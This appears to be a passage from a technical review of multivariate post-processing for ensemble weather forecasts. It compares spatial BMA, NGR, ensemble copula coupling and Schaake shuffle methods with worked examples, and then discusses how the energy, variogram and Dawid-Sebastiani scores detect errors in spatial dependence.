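Here ρ_k is the error correlation for member k, d_ij is the distance between the sites, and m̄ᵢ is the weighted mean of the members at site i. The first term depends only on distance. The second is the covariance of the members, which depends on where the sites are and on what the members forecast that day. It can make the total negative, for instance if the members disagree about which of two valleys will be colder.

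Feldmann and colleagues attribute this varying covariance to the random choice of member and to each member having its own correlation function. The formula shows that the covariance varies this way only if the members' forecasts differ. If all members made the same forecast, the second term would vanish, leaving an average of functions of distance, which is itself a function of distance.

In spatial NGR, the day's ensemble affects the standard deviations but not the correlations. The variances are more flexible than in BMA, however. NGR fits a coefficient d that can reduce or amplify the effect of the members' spread, which BMA always adds to σ₀² in full. The locally adaptive version of NGR also adjusts the variance to each site, whereas BMA uses the same σ₀² throughout the region. Spatial NGR takes less computation to fit because it needs one correlation function instead of one for each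 member. For the 20-member German ensemble, it needs one variogram fit a day instead of 20.

### Two members disagree about a front

Suppose that stations A, B, C and D lie 100 km apart on a line from west to east, and a cold front is crossing them eastwards. The air is at 2 °C behind the front and 10 °C ahead of it. Two equally weighted members disagree about its speed:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
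| Fast member | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C | 10 °C |
| Slow member | 2 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| Average | 2 °C | 6 °C | 6 °C | 10 °C |

Let σ₀ be 2 °C, and let every error field have θ = 0.1 and r = 100 km, so errors at neighbouring stations have a correlation of 0.33. At B and C, each member lies 4 °C from the average, so Spatial BMA has a variance of 4 + 16 = 20 there, compared with 4 at A and D. NGR has the same variances if c = 4 and d = 0.5, because the ensemble variance S² is 32 at B and C, which gives 4 + 0.5 × 32 = 20. GOP adds errors with a standard deviation of 2.8 °C to the fast member.

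| | GOP | Spatial BMA | Spatial NGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation at A | 2.8 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Standard deviation at B | 2.8 °C | 4.5 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Correlation of A and B | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Correlation of B and C | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Chance that B is above 10 °C | 0.2% | 25% | 19% |
| Chance that B is between 4 and 8 °C | 22% | 16% | 35% |
| Chance that C is over 5 °C warmer than B | 6% | 1.5% | 17% |

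GOP gives the slow front almost no probability. Spatial NGR allows for warm air at B, but its most likely temperature there is 6 °C, which matches neither air mass. Its average map replaces one sharp front with two weak ones. It also often simulates a large temperature difference between B and C, although both members put those stations in the same air mass. Spatial BMA keeps B and C in the same air mass because each of its maps starts from one complete forecast. Its correlation between A and B differs widely from its correlation between B and C, even though the stations in each pair are 100 km apart.

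Spatial BMA may still be wrong. The real front may move at an intermediate speed and lie between B and C, making C about 8 °C warmer than B. With only two ensemble members, spatial BMA gives such a difference a very low probability, and spatial NGR is closer to the truth, though only by accident. A larger ensemble would help if some of its members put the front between the two stations.

### How often do members disagree this much?

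Raftery and colleagues describe a forecast for Packwood, Washington, in June 2000. After bias correction, two ensemble members predicted about 12 °C and three predicted between 17.7 and 19.3 °C. The BMA distribution had two peaks, and the weighted mean, 15.3 °C, lay between them. The observed temperature was 19.5 °C.

Such cases were uncommon, and most of the BMA distributions in their data had a single peak. Two equally weighted normal distributions with the same standard deviation form two peaks only if their means differ by more than twice that standard deviation. With the land value of σ₀² from February 2004, the members' forecasts would have to differ by more than 5.6 °C.

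The deflation factors give a rough idea of the average disagreement between members. The weighted average of v_k − σ₀² over the members is twice the variance between them. For the February 2004 forecast, this implies that disagreement contributed about 3% of the predictive variance on land and 10% over the ocean. The land figure is probably somewhat too low because of the Navy member's sill. The second term in the covariance formula was therefore small on a typical day in that period. So any advantage of spatial BMA over spatial NGR would have come mainly from the few days when the members disagreed sharply.

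## Can the dependence be borrowed from the ensemble or from past weather instead?

Each map from spatial BMA starts from one complete model run. Reordering methods also use complete weather patterns, but copy only the rank order of the values. The forecaster calibrates each site separately, then arranges the calibrated values into fields with the same rank order as a template. In ensemble copula coupling (ECC) the template is the raw ensemble, and in the Schaake shuffle it is a set of past observations, so neither method needs a correlation function.

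### Ensemble copula coupling by hand

Suppose three ensemble members give 4, 6 and 5 °C at site A and 1, 3 and 2 °C at site B. NGR has produced calibrated forecasts for both sites, and the forecaster takes three equally spaced quantiles from each: 3, 5 and 7 °C at A, and −1, 1.5 and 4 °C at B. Member 1 is the coldest at both sites, so it gets the lowest quantile at both. Member 2 gets the highest and member 3 the middle.

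| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast at A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Raw forecast at B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank at A and at B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ECC forecast at A | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| ECC forecast at B | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |

The three resulting fields are (3, −1), (7, 4) and (5, 1.5). If the raw forecasts at B had been 3, 1 and 2 °C, the fields would be (3, 4), (7, −1) and (5, 1.5). Each site would still have the same three values, and therefore the same CRPS, but the average of the two sites would range only from 3 to 3.5 °C instead of from 1 to 5.5 °C.

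ECC can be written in terms of copulas. With M members and L sites, the empirical copula of the raw ensemble is

E(i₁/M, …, i_L/M) = (number of members with rank at most i₁ at site 1, …, and at most i_L at site L) / M

In the example, E(1/3, 1/3) is 1/3, because one member in three has the lowest rank at both sites. It would be 1/9 if the ranks at the two sites were independent. Schefzik and colleagues use a finite-sample version of Sklar's theorem to show that the ECC forecast combines the calibrated marginals with exactly this copula. The ECC forecast therefore has the same rank correlation between any two sites as the raw ensemble.

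ECC is only useful if the raw ensemble's rank order is realistic. It can use members that are all too warm or too close together, because calibration corrects both faults. But if members that are warm at A are also warm at B, the real temperatures must tend to exceed their forecasts at both sites together. Schefzik and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for modern weather models, which solve equations describing the physical links between neighbouring places. They compared one ensemble forecast of pressure in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg with the previous month's observations and found very similar patterns, but they warn that the agreement won't be this good every day.

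### Quantiles, random draws and member-by-member correction

For the calibrated values, Schefzik and colleagues tried equally spaced quantiles, random draws and a transformation of each ensemble member. For pressure in the three cities, the energy score was 1.428 hPa with quantiles, 1.442 with the transformation and 1.454 with random draws, compared with 1.473 for independent forecasts. Random draws achieved less than half the improvement that quantiles did.

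The transformation fits a smooth distribution to the raw members at a site, finds the probability that each member has in it, and takes the calibrated quantile with the same probability. If both distributions are normal, this reduces to

x̃ = μ̃ + (σ̃/σ)(x − μ)

where μ and σ are the raw ensemble's mean and standard deviation, and μ̃ and σ̃ are the calibrated ones. At site A, the raw values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The calibrated distribution has the same mean and a standard deviation of about 3, so 4, 6 and 5 become 2, 8 and 5. This preserves ordinary correlations as well as rank correlations.

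Member-by-member correction applies this kind of formula directly. It shifts the ensemble mean and multiplies each member's departure from the mean by a positive factor, so the order of the members never changes. According to Vannitsem and colleagues, forecasters estimate all the parameters together, by minimising the CRPS or by maximum likelihood. The method relies on the ensemble's rank order as much as ECC does. It is also less suited to rain, because all the dry members at a site receive the same corrected value, even if the raw ensemble has too many of them.

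### The Schaake shuffle

The Schaake shuffle, which Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes the ranks from observations on past dates instead of from the ensemble members. Suppose that A and B recorded 8 and 3 °C on one date, 2 and 1 °C on another, and 5 and 6 °C on a third. The ranks are 3, 1 and 2 at A, and 2, 1 and 3 at B. Arranging the calibrated quantiles above by these ranks gives the fields (7, 1.5), (3, −1) and (5, 4), which don't contain the observed values.

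The number of fields depends on the number of dates, not on the size of the ensemble, so a forecaster with a long archive can use 200 dates and 200 quantiles. The simplest version picks dates at random from the same time of year. *COBASE*, for example, used dates within 14 days of the forecast's calendar date.

Such a template has the same kind of dependence in calm weather as in a gale. It also describes how the weather at different sites varies together, but the forecaster needs to know how the forecast errors vary together. Suppose the predictable part of the temperature has a variance of 12 and is the same at two sites, and the errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.3. The observed temperatures then have a correlation of (12 + 0.3 × 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.83. The calibrated means already contain the predictable part, so using this correlation for the errors would make the errors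 at the two sites far too similar.

### Choosing better dates

Choosing dates with similar weather reduces this problem. If the predictable part has a variance of only 1 among the chosen dates, the correlation in the example falls to (1 + 1.2)/5 = 0.44, much closer to the errors' correlation of 0.3.

The similarity-based Schaake shuffle looks for dates on which the ensemble forecast resembled today's. In the version that *COBASE* uses, the distance between today's forecast and that for a past date is

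Δ = √[ (1/d) Σ (difference in ensemble mean)² + (1/d) Σ (difference in ensemble standard deviation)² ]

where the sums run over the d sites, or over all combinations of site and weather quantity. In the example, today's ensemble has means of 5 and 2 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C at both sites. A date with means of 5.2 and 2.4 and standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.9 has Δ = 0.39. One with means of 6 and 1 and standard deviations of 1.5 has Δ = 1.12, so the forecaster would prefer the first. The forecaster then takes the ranks from the observations on the chosen dates, not from the old forecasts.

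*A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* points out that this method, unlike ECC, works for ensembles whose members come from different models. But it needs past forecasts as well as past observations. *COBASE* could not test it on Austria's current regional ensemble, which became operational in 2023, because too few past forecasts were available.

The minimum-divergence Schaake shuffle compares past observations with today's calibrated distributions instead, so its search does not need old forecasts. As Lakatos describes it, the forecaster calculates a prediction interval for each site and prefers dates whose observations agree with them. In the example, the 80% intervals run from 1.2 to 8.8 °C at A and from −3.3 to 6.3 °C at B. A date with 8 °C at A and 3 °C at B would be a good candidate, but one with 12 °C and 9 °C would not.

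### Dual ECC

Calibration usually widens the ensemble's spread, which can turn tiny differences in the raw forecasts into large ones. Suppose one member forecasts 5.0 °C at one grid point and 5.1 °C at the next, while a second member forecasts 5.1 °C and then 5.0 °C. Both raw maps are smooth. If calibration replaces the lower value at each point with 3 °C and the higher with 7 °C, the first member's map jumps from 3 to 7 °C.

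Ben Bouallègue, Heppelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts*, saw the same effect over time, as wind forecasts that fluctuated too much from hour to hour. Their remedy, dual ECC, also uses the correlations of past forecast errors:

1. Apply ECC.
2. For each member, calculate the correction that ECC has made, which is the ECC value minus the raw value at each point.
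3. Multiply these corrections by the square root of the correlation matrix of past errors (the matrix that gives the correlation matrix when multiplied by itself).
4. Add the adjusted corrections to the raw member.
5. Reorder the calibrated quantiles by the ranks of these adjusted members.

For example, suppose ECC changes one member by −2, +1 and −2 °C at three neighbouring stations, and the past errors at every pair of stations have a correlation of 0.8. Step 3 turns these corrections into −2.1, −0.7 and −2.1 °C. The middle correction is now negative like the other two, so the member will probably rank lower at that station and the jump will shrink or disappear.

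If calibration shifts all members equally, or if past errors are uncorrelated, the ranks stay the same and dual ECC reduces to ECC. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested dual ECC on wind at seven stations over three months, using correlations between successive hours. It did at least as well as ECC in every respect they examined. The same steps work for correlations between stations, but the forecaster then needs past errors at every site, whereas plain ECC needs no observations for its template. Lakatos describes a different version of the method, which transforms each raw member's departure from the ensemble mean and adds the result to the ECC member, so results for "dual ECC" may not all refer to the same procedure.

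### Reordering or a fitted error field?

ECC's main attraction is that the dependence can change with the day's weather. In the earlier example of two members that disagree about a front, both stations between the two predicted positions are cold in the fast member and warm in the slow one. ECC therefore makes them both cold or both warm in any one field, as spatial BMA does and spatial NGR often does not. But the temperatures still come from the marginals. NGR's normal distribution would put both stations at 4.1 °C in one field and 7.9 °C in the other, although the air masses are at 2 and 10 °C. BMA's two-peaked distribution would give 2.9 and 9.1 °C.

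ECC also needs very little computation, because it only has to sort the members at each site. Schefzik and colleagues give the example of five weather quantities on a grid of 500 × 500 points, at ten heights and 72 lead times. That makes 900 million values per member, which can still be sorted but are far too many for a covariance matrix. ECC handles dependence between places, times and quantities in the same way, while a fitted error field would need a model for each.

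Most ensembles are small, which limits ECC because it produces only one field per member. With 20 members, the forecast chance of frost somewhere on a route can only change in steps of 5%. Möller and colleagues obtained 5,000 fields from a 50-member ensemble by drawing 100 plausible sets of NGR coefficients and applying ECC to 50 quantiles for each set. The larger set of fields represents the marginals in more detail, but it still contains only the 50 rank patterns of the original members.

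Small ensembles also contain chance correlations. If two distant stations have unrelated errors, the rank correlation between them still has a standard deviation of 1/√19 = 0.23 in a 20-member ensemble and 0.14 in a 50-member one. ECC reproduces these chance correlations along with the real ones. They largely average out over a season, but they can make the forecast of a regional average too certain or too uncertain on a given day. A fitted error field avoids this by pooling many days and station pairs. The 20 German members may contain less information than 20 independent members would, because they are driven by four global models, with five versions of the physics for each. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues note that members driven by the same global model cluster together when large-scale weather dominates the uncertainty.

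For stations close together, ECC tends to make the dependence too strong. A weather model cannot represent variation smaller than its grid cells, and forecasters usually interpolate its output to the stations. The ensemble members therefore have nearly the same ranks at two stations in the same grid cell, however different the stations' surroundings. A fitted error field represents this local variation with a nugget, but ECC has no equivalent. This lack of local variation probably helps explain why Feldmann and colleagues found that ECC underestimated temperature differences between German stations within 50 km of each other. On their maps, ECC also produced sharp transitions wherever the ranks changed.

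ECC requires interchangeable members, which differ only by random perturbations. Suppose one member uses a version of the physics that makes it 2 °C too warm everywhere. It will often be the warmest member at every station, so ECC will give it the highest quantile almost everywhere. The resulting dependence reflects that member's permanent fault and little of today's uncertainty. Removing each member's bias before ranking would help, but members may also differ in other ways.

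Rain is also hard to reorder because many of its values are zero. Suppose 15 of 20 members are dry at a site but the calibrated chance of rain is 50%. Ten of the reordered fields must then have rain there, but only five members do, so five dry members must be assigned rain. If the forecaster picks those five at random at each site, rain appears and disappears abruptly between neighbouring places. Vannitsem and colleagues mention methods that smooth such jumps or break the ties between dry members more realistically. The two-field model for rain avoids the problem because its latent field has a value even at dry sites.

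The Schaake shuffle works even when ensemble members are not interchangeable, but it needs observations from the same dates at every site. On a model grid, where most points have no station, the forecaster would need gridded estimates of past weather. A fitted correlation function can give the correlation between any two points.

### COBASE

Copula-based shuffling (COBASE), the method from Flos and colleagues described earlier, orders calibrated quantiles by the ranks of values simulated from a fitted copula. It needs no forecasts older than the 30-day training window and can produce any number of fields.

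*COBASE* tested the method on one-day temperature forecasts from a 17-member Austrian ensemble for three groups of three stations: one in a single valley, one on mountain peaks and one scattered across the country. It also tested the method on 51-member forecasts of temperature and dew point, a measure of humidity, at six Dutch stations. The table gives the energy scores; lower is better.

| | Valley | Peaks | Scattered | Netherlands |
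|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, random draws | 2.62 | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.71 |
| COBASE with Gaussian copula | 2.53 | 2.21 | 1.94 | 2.69 |
| Similarity-based shuffle, random draws | 2.62 | 2.28 | 1.98 | 2.71 |
| Similarity-based shuffle, quantiles | 2.53 | 2.21 | 1.93 | 2.69 |
| Schaake shuffle, quantiles | 2.60 | 2.23 | 1.96 | 2.76 |
| ECC, quantiles | 2.66 | 2.21 | 1.95 | 2.70 |

Replacing random draws with quantiles improved the score by 2% to 3% in Austria and by 0.6% in the Netherlands, where the larger sample already represented the marginals fairly well. When COBASE and the similarity-based shuffle both used quantiles, their scores were within 0.3% of each other in all four groups. COBASE and the ordinary Gaussian copula use the same fitted dependence, so COBASE's advantage over the copula comes from better sampling of the marginals.

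The variogram score, which compares predicted and observed differences between sites, separates the methods more clearly in the valley. It was 47.8 for the similarity-based shuffle, 48.4 for COBASE, 51.0 for the Schaake shuffle and 53.3 for ECC. ECC was applied to stations that were close together relative to the Austrian model's 10.9 km grid spacing, and to members that were not interchangeable because they used different physics.

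The two shuffles had an advantage in the comparison that they would not have in practice, because they drew on about four years of data, including dates after the forecast, while COBASE used only the preceding 30 days. On the other hand, three stations require only three correlations, which can be estimated tolerably well from 30 days of data. A network of 500 stations has 124,750 pairs and would need a simpler structure, such as the exponential correlation function. COBASE still draws its ranks at random, so with 17 fields the dependence varies noticeably from one simulation to the next.

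The choice of copula made little difference. In the valley, three alternatives to the Gaussian copula had energy scores between 2.55 and 2.56 when combined with COBASE.

### Score-Optimized Copula Coupling

In October 2026, Lakatos proposed a way to construct a template without taking it from the ensemble, past weather or a fitted copula. Score-Optimized Copula Coupling searches for the rank order that would have given the best scores on past forecasts. The template is a table with a row for each station and a column for each field. With 129 stations and 50 fields there are (50!)¹²⁹ possible tables, so the algorithm improves one table step by step:

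1. Start with the ranks of 50 past observations, as in the Schaake shuffle.
2. Reorder the calibrated quantiles for every training day by these ranks, and calculate the loss.
3. Pick a station and two fields at random, and swap their ranks at that station.
4. Calculate the loss again. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the algorithm has tried 50,000 swaps.

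The loss is a weighted mix of the average energy score (ES) and variogram score (VS), each divided by its value for the starting template:

loss = α ES/ES_start + (1 − α) VS/VS_start

The starting template therefore has a loss of 1. For example, the algorithm might start from the ECC fields (3, −1), (7, 4) and (5, 1.5), with α = 0.5 and a single training day with observations of 6 and 3 °C. Swapping the ranks of the first two fields at B gives (3, 4), (7, −1) and (5, 1.5). The energy score rises from 1.32 to 1.61. The average difference between the sites rises from 3.5 to 4.2 °C, further from the observed 3 °C, so the variogram score becomes 5.4 times as large. The loss increases to 3.3, so the algorithm undoes the swap.

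The search is fast because each swap changes only a few terms of the two scores. In Lakatos's experiments, each search took less than six minutes on a desktop computer. The calibrated values at each station stay the same, so the search cannot change the marginal distributions.

The basic version uses one template for all later forecasts, whatever the weather, which makes it more like a fitted error field than like ECC. A second version updates the template daily, starting from the previous day's template and testing another 50 or 100 swaps on data from the most recent 30 or 60 days. This captures gradual changes but not the difference between a calm night and a windy one. Because the algorithm accepts only swaps that bring an immediate improvement, it can also get stuck at a template that no single swap improves, even if two swaps together would. The template covers only the stations in the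 training data, so the method can't map the areas between them.

Fitting such a flexible template risks overfitting. For wind speed, one version adjusted 129 × 50 = 6,450 ranks using 30 days of data, or at most 3,870 observations. Lakatos checked for overfitting by testing the optimised templates on later months, where they still had better energy and variogram scores than the competing methods.

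The new method is trained on the same scores that later rank the methods, which gives it an advantage even on separate test data. ECC does not use these scores at all. Lakatos tuned the Schaake shuffles on them, choosing the settings, such as archive length, that gave the lowest loss over the test months themselves. But that adjusts only a few settings, whereas the new method adjusts every rank. The scores also leave much of the joint distribution undetermined. The version of the variogram score that Lakatos uses depends only on the average absolute difference between each pair of stations, and many joint distributions share the same averages. A template could match all of these averages and still give the wrong probability of gales at 20 stations at once. Lakatos acknowledges that optimising the two scores may worsen other aspects of the forecast, and tried adding penalties for uneven multivariate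 rank histograms to the loss. A fairer comparison would use a criterion not used in training or tuning, such as the CRPS for the highest wind speed in a region.

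## How can a joint forecast be scored?

Adding spatial correlation to calibrated single-site forecasts does not change the score at any site, so the average score over the network stays the same too. *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026) illustrates this with artificial forecasts that have the same marginal distributions but different spatial dependence. Apart from sampling noise, the average CRPS is the same whether the simulated fields are smooth or rough. Only a score that uses the values at several sites together can detect the difference.

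### Energy, variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores

The energy score extends the CRPS to several sites by replacing absolute differences with distances between whole fields:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the vector of observations, and X and X′ are independent fields drawn from the forecast F. The distance ‖X − y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the sites. With one site, the energy score equals the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution has the lowest expected score.

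The variogram score of order p compares differences between pairs of sites:

VS_p(F, y) = Σ w_ij (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²

The sum runs over all pairs, and the weights w_ij are usually all 1. Some papers count every pair twice, which doubles the score but does not change how forecasts rank. Common choices of p are 0.5, 1 and 2. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because a wrong forecast can match the expected differences.

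The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ:

DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The determinant is small when the forecast is sharp or strongly correlated. The second term, a quadratic form, is large when the errors are improbable under Σ. For example, opposite errors at two sites add a lot to this term if the forecast has a strong positive correlation between the sites. For a normal forecast, the score is equivalent to the negative logarithm of the predictive density. It is proper but, in general, not strictly proper. Feldmann and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but their 2014 preprint gives both terms a minus sign. In the version above, lower scores are better.

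### Two sites with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose the errors at two sites each have a standard deviation of 1 °C and their correlation is 0.8. One forecaster issues this distribution, while another issues one with the same marginals but assumes the errors are independent. For each scoring rule, we can calculate how much worse the second forecaster scores on average.

For the Dawid-Sebastiani score, the expected quadratic form is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ₀, where Σ₀ is the true covariance matrix. If Σ = Σ₀, this is the trace of the identity matrix, which is 2. The determinant of Σ is then 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the expected score is ln 0.36 + 2 = 0.98. If the forecast instead assumes independence, Σ is the identity matrix, so its log determinant is 0 and the expected quadratic form is the trace of Σ₀, which is 2. The expected score is therefore 2, which is worse by −ln 0.36 = 1.02.

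For the variogram score of order 2, let D be the observed difference between the sites. It has variance 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. If the forecaster expects a squared difference of m, the expected score for the pair is

E(D² − m)² = Var(D²) + (0.4 − m)²

The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has variance 2v², so Var(D²) = 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. The correct forecast has m = 0.4 and a score of 0.32. A forecast that assumes independence has m = 2 and a score of 0.32 + 1.6² = 2.88, nine times as high.

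The expected energy score has no equally simple formula, but numerical integration gives 0.843 for the correct forecast and 0.868 for the one that assumes independence, an increase of 2.9%.

| | Correct forecast | Independence | Average difference | Standard deviation of the daily difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.843 | 0.868 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Variogram score, order 2 | 0.32 | 2.88 | 2.56 | 1.81 |
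| Dawid-Sebastiani score | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 1.60 |

### Is the energy score too insensitive?

In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) raised concerns about the small change in the energy score. They simulated 1,000 observations of two quantities from a normal distribution and compared the true distribution with forecasts that had the wrong mean, variance or correlation. They then calculated the percentage by which each forecast's average energy score exceeded the true distribution's. When the true correlation was 0.8, every error in the correlation raised the score by less than 4%, and a forecast correlation of 0.4 raised it by less than 2%.

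Errors in the mean had much larger effects, but the comparison was uneven, because some of these errors were more than ten standard deviations.

Pinson and Tastu also derived a limit on how much a forecast's energy score can increase when it wrongly treats sites as independent. The worst case they considered is a forecast of independence for n sites that always have identical errors. The distance between two such fields is √n times the difference at one site, so the correct forecast has an expected energy score of σ√(n/π). For two sites with σ = 1, this is 0.798. The independent forecast scores 0.857, which is 7.4% higher. The limit rises with the number of sites but stays below 15%.

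Real networks stay well below this upper limit because errors at distant stations are only weakly correlated. For the ten stations in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, ignoring the correlation raises the energy score by about 2.5%. Feldmann and colleagues found that the insensitivity worsened as they scored more locations together, so they calculated energy scores for a small group of stations instead of the whole German network.

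A small percentage change is not necessarily hard to detect, however. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, object that Pinson and Tastu did not compare the change with its day-to-day noise. They use the Diebold-Mariano test, which scores two forecasts against the same observations and takes the difference each day. If the differences on separate days are independent, the test statistic is

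t = √N × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the daily differences)

for N days. Values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. In the two-site example, the average difference is about 0.6 standard deviations for both the energy score and the Dawid-Sebastiani score. Either score needs roughly ten days for t to reach 2, even though one changes by 2.9% and the other by 104%.

The percentage increase in the Dawid-Sebastiani score is arbitrary because it depends on the temperature unit. Converting the temperatures to Fahrenheit adds 4 ln 1.8 = 2.35 to both forecasts' scores, which lowers the increase from 104% to 31% without changing the difference between the scores or the test result.

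Ziel and Berk repeated the earlier experiment with 512 observations and 16,384 simulated values per forecast. When the two quantities were truly independent, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more for forecast correlations of at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The corresponding thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score of order 1.

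A second experiment made the errors comparable by using wrong means, variances and correlations that each reduced the expected log-likelihood by the same amount. The average statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the energy score and from 5 to 9 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score. So the energy score was somewhat less powerful but still detected every kind of error.

They also propose scores that separate the dependence from the marginals. Their copula energy score is the energy score calculated on the temperatures' PIT values. Multiplying it by the average CRPS gives a score for the whole forecast. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, this combined score rose by about 12%, compared with 5% for the ordinary energy score. But its test statistics were lower, so the larger increase did not give the test more power.

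The copula scores are also difficult to apply because the PIT values should come from the true marginals, which are unknown. Using the forecast's own marginals instead can reward a forecast whose marginals are wrong. Ziel and Berk therefore replace each site's PIT values by their ranks over the whole test period. The difficulty largely disappears when all the competing forecasts have the same marginals, as spatial NGR and the reordering methods do if they start from the same NGR fit.

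Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, judged the energy score less favourably. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each data set. They treated each model in turn as the truth, simulated 5,000 observations from it for each test date, and scored all eight models. Their error rate is the share of single observations for which a wrong model gets a better score than the true one. In the two-site example, the forecast that assumes independence gets a better order-2 variogram score than the correct forecast whenever the sites differ by more than 1.1 °C, which happens on 8% of days.

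The table shows their results. The error rates are for the case where the true model's volatilities and correlations changed from day to day. The ranges cover the three data sets, and the last column averages over all the true models and data sets.

| | Error rate | Average score divided by the true model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | 31–32% | 2.79 |
| Variogram score, order 1 | 39–42% | 5.30 |
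| Variogram score, order 2 | 50–54% | 78.13 |
| Energy score | 39–42% | 1.23 |

The order-2 variogram score had by far the largest ratio and the worst error rate, which supports Ziel and Berk's objection to percentage changes. But the order-0.5 score did better than the energy score.

These results may not apply to temperature. Financial returns have far more extreme values than temperature errors, and the order-2 score depends on the fourth power of the differences. In the two-site example, a faulty thermometer that makes the sites differ by 3 °C produces an order-2 score of 74, about 230 times the normal average, and an order-0.5 score of 1.16, 15 times its average. Order 2 works well for clean, normally distributed errors, but order 0.5 is safer when the data contain outliers. Many of the financial models also differed in their marginals, so the error rates do not reflect errors in the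 dependence alone.

### Errors that a score cannot detect

A forecast that is 5 °C too warm at every site has the same variogram score as the same forecast without the bias, because the bias cancels in every difference. Errors in the spread can also cancel. If two sites have the same forecast mean, the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the expected squared difference between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is 0.4 both for σ² = 1 with ρ = 0.8 and for σ² = 2 with ρ = 0.9, so the order-2 score is the same for both forecasts, although the second is much less certain about the regional average. The score also doesn't depend on the sign of a difference. With only two sites, a forecast that site A will be 3 °C warmer than B scores the same as one that B will be 3 °C warmer than A. The variogram score should therefore be used together with the CRPS at each site.

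The variogram score also takes longer to detect a correlation that is too strong than one that is too weak. If the forecast correlation is 0.8 but the sites are independent, the average order-2 difference is again 2.56, but its daily standard deviation is 9.05 instead of 1.81. The test then needs about 50 days, compared with about 20 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score.

The Dawid-Sebastiani score is the same for any two forecasts with the same means and covariances. When two ensemble members place a front in different positions, the spatial BMA forecast distribution can have two peaks, one for each air mass. A normal distribution with the same means and covariances would receive the same score, even though it puts its highest probability between the peaks.

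Ziel and Berk tested a similar case with three quantities, adding 5 to one of them chosen at random each time. Neither the Dawid-Sebastiani score nor the variogram score reliably identified the true distribution among eight candidates. The energy score did, with average test statistics between about 4 and 14.

The energy score doesn't have this blind spot in principle, but it gives little credit for a near miss. Skok and Pic used a field 101 grid points long and shifted a forecast bump away from the observed one. At a shift of about 15 points, the energy score was no better than for a forecast with no bump. The average CRPS and the squared error behaved similarly. Verification researchers call this the double penalty, because the forecast is penalized once for missing the observed bump and again for putting a bump in the wrong place. A forecast with a sharp front slightly out of place may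 therefore score worse than one with no sharp front.

### Scores from small ensembles

The formulas above assume that the forecast distribution is known exactly, but ECC and the raw ensemble consist of a limited number of fields. The usual sample version of the energy score for K fields x₁, …, x_K is

(1/K) Σ ‖x_k − y‖ − (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ ‖x_k − x_l‖

The double sum includes the K cases in which a field is paired with itself, and the distance is zero. The second term is therefore too small on average, which raises the expected score by

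(1/K) × ½ E‖X − X′‖

In the two-site example this is 0.843/K, so 20 random fields from the correct forecast have an expected score of 0.885, worse than the 0.868 of a very large sample from an independent forecast. With fewer than about 34 fields, the loss from the sample size exceeds the gain from getting the correlation right.

A fair score removes this effect, so its expected value does not depend on the number of fields. The fair energy score divides the double sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K². Only pairs of different fields contribute to the sum, so this makes the second term correct on average. Ziel and Berk describe estimates that also pair different fields but are faster for large samples, where the number of pairs grows with the square of K. One such estimate matches the first half of the sample with the second half. Pinson and Tastu needed more than 12 hours on eight processor cores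 to calculate one year of energy scores for a wind-power problem with 645 dimensions and only ten fields per forecast.

The sample variogram score is too high on average by the variance of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p divided by the number of fields K, summed over the pairs. A fair version estimates this excess from the fields and subtracts it. For the correct forecast in the two-site example, the correction with 20 fields is small, 0.32/20 = 0.016. Ziel and Berk likewise found that the variogram score worked fairly well with as few as 16 fields, whereas the energy score needed around 1,000 to reach its full power in some cases.

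Fair formulas are valid only for random draws. Many reordering methods use equally spaced quantiles, which are not independent. Suppose a forecaster represents a standard normal distribution by its three quartiles, −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The fair formula for the CRPS gives an expected score of 0.46, which is better than the true distribution's 0.56. The ordinary formula gives 0.61. Using the ordinary formula and giving every method the same number of fields is therefore better for forecasts made from quantiles.

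The Dawid-Sebastiani score is the most fragile because it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. With K fields and n sites, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse unless K is greater than n. Even then, the fields may by chance vary very little in some direction, and an ordinary error in that direction makes the quadratic form very large.

Take seven stations and random fields from a perfect normal forecast. The quadratic form should average 7, but with 20 fields it averages

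7 × (1 + 1/20) × 19/11 = 12.7

The estimated log determinant is too low by 1.7 on average, but the score is still about 4 points too high overall. With ten fields, the quadratic form averages 69, and with eight or nine its expected value is infinite. These increases in the score can easily exceed the benefit of modelling the dependence.

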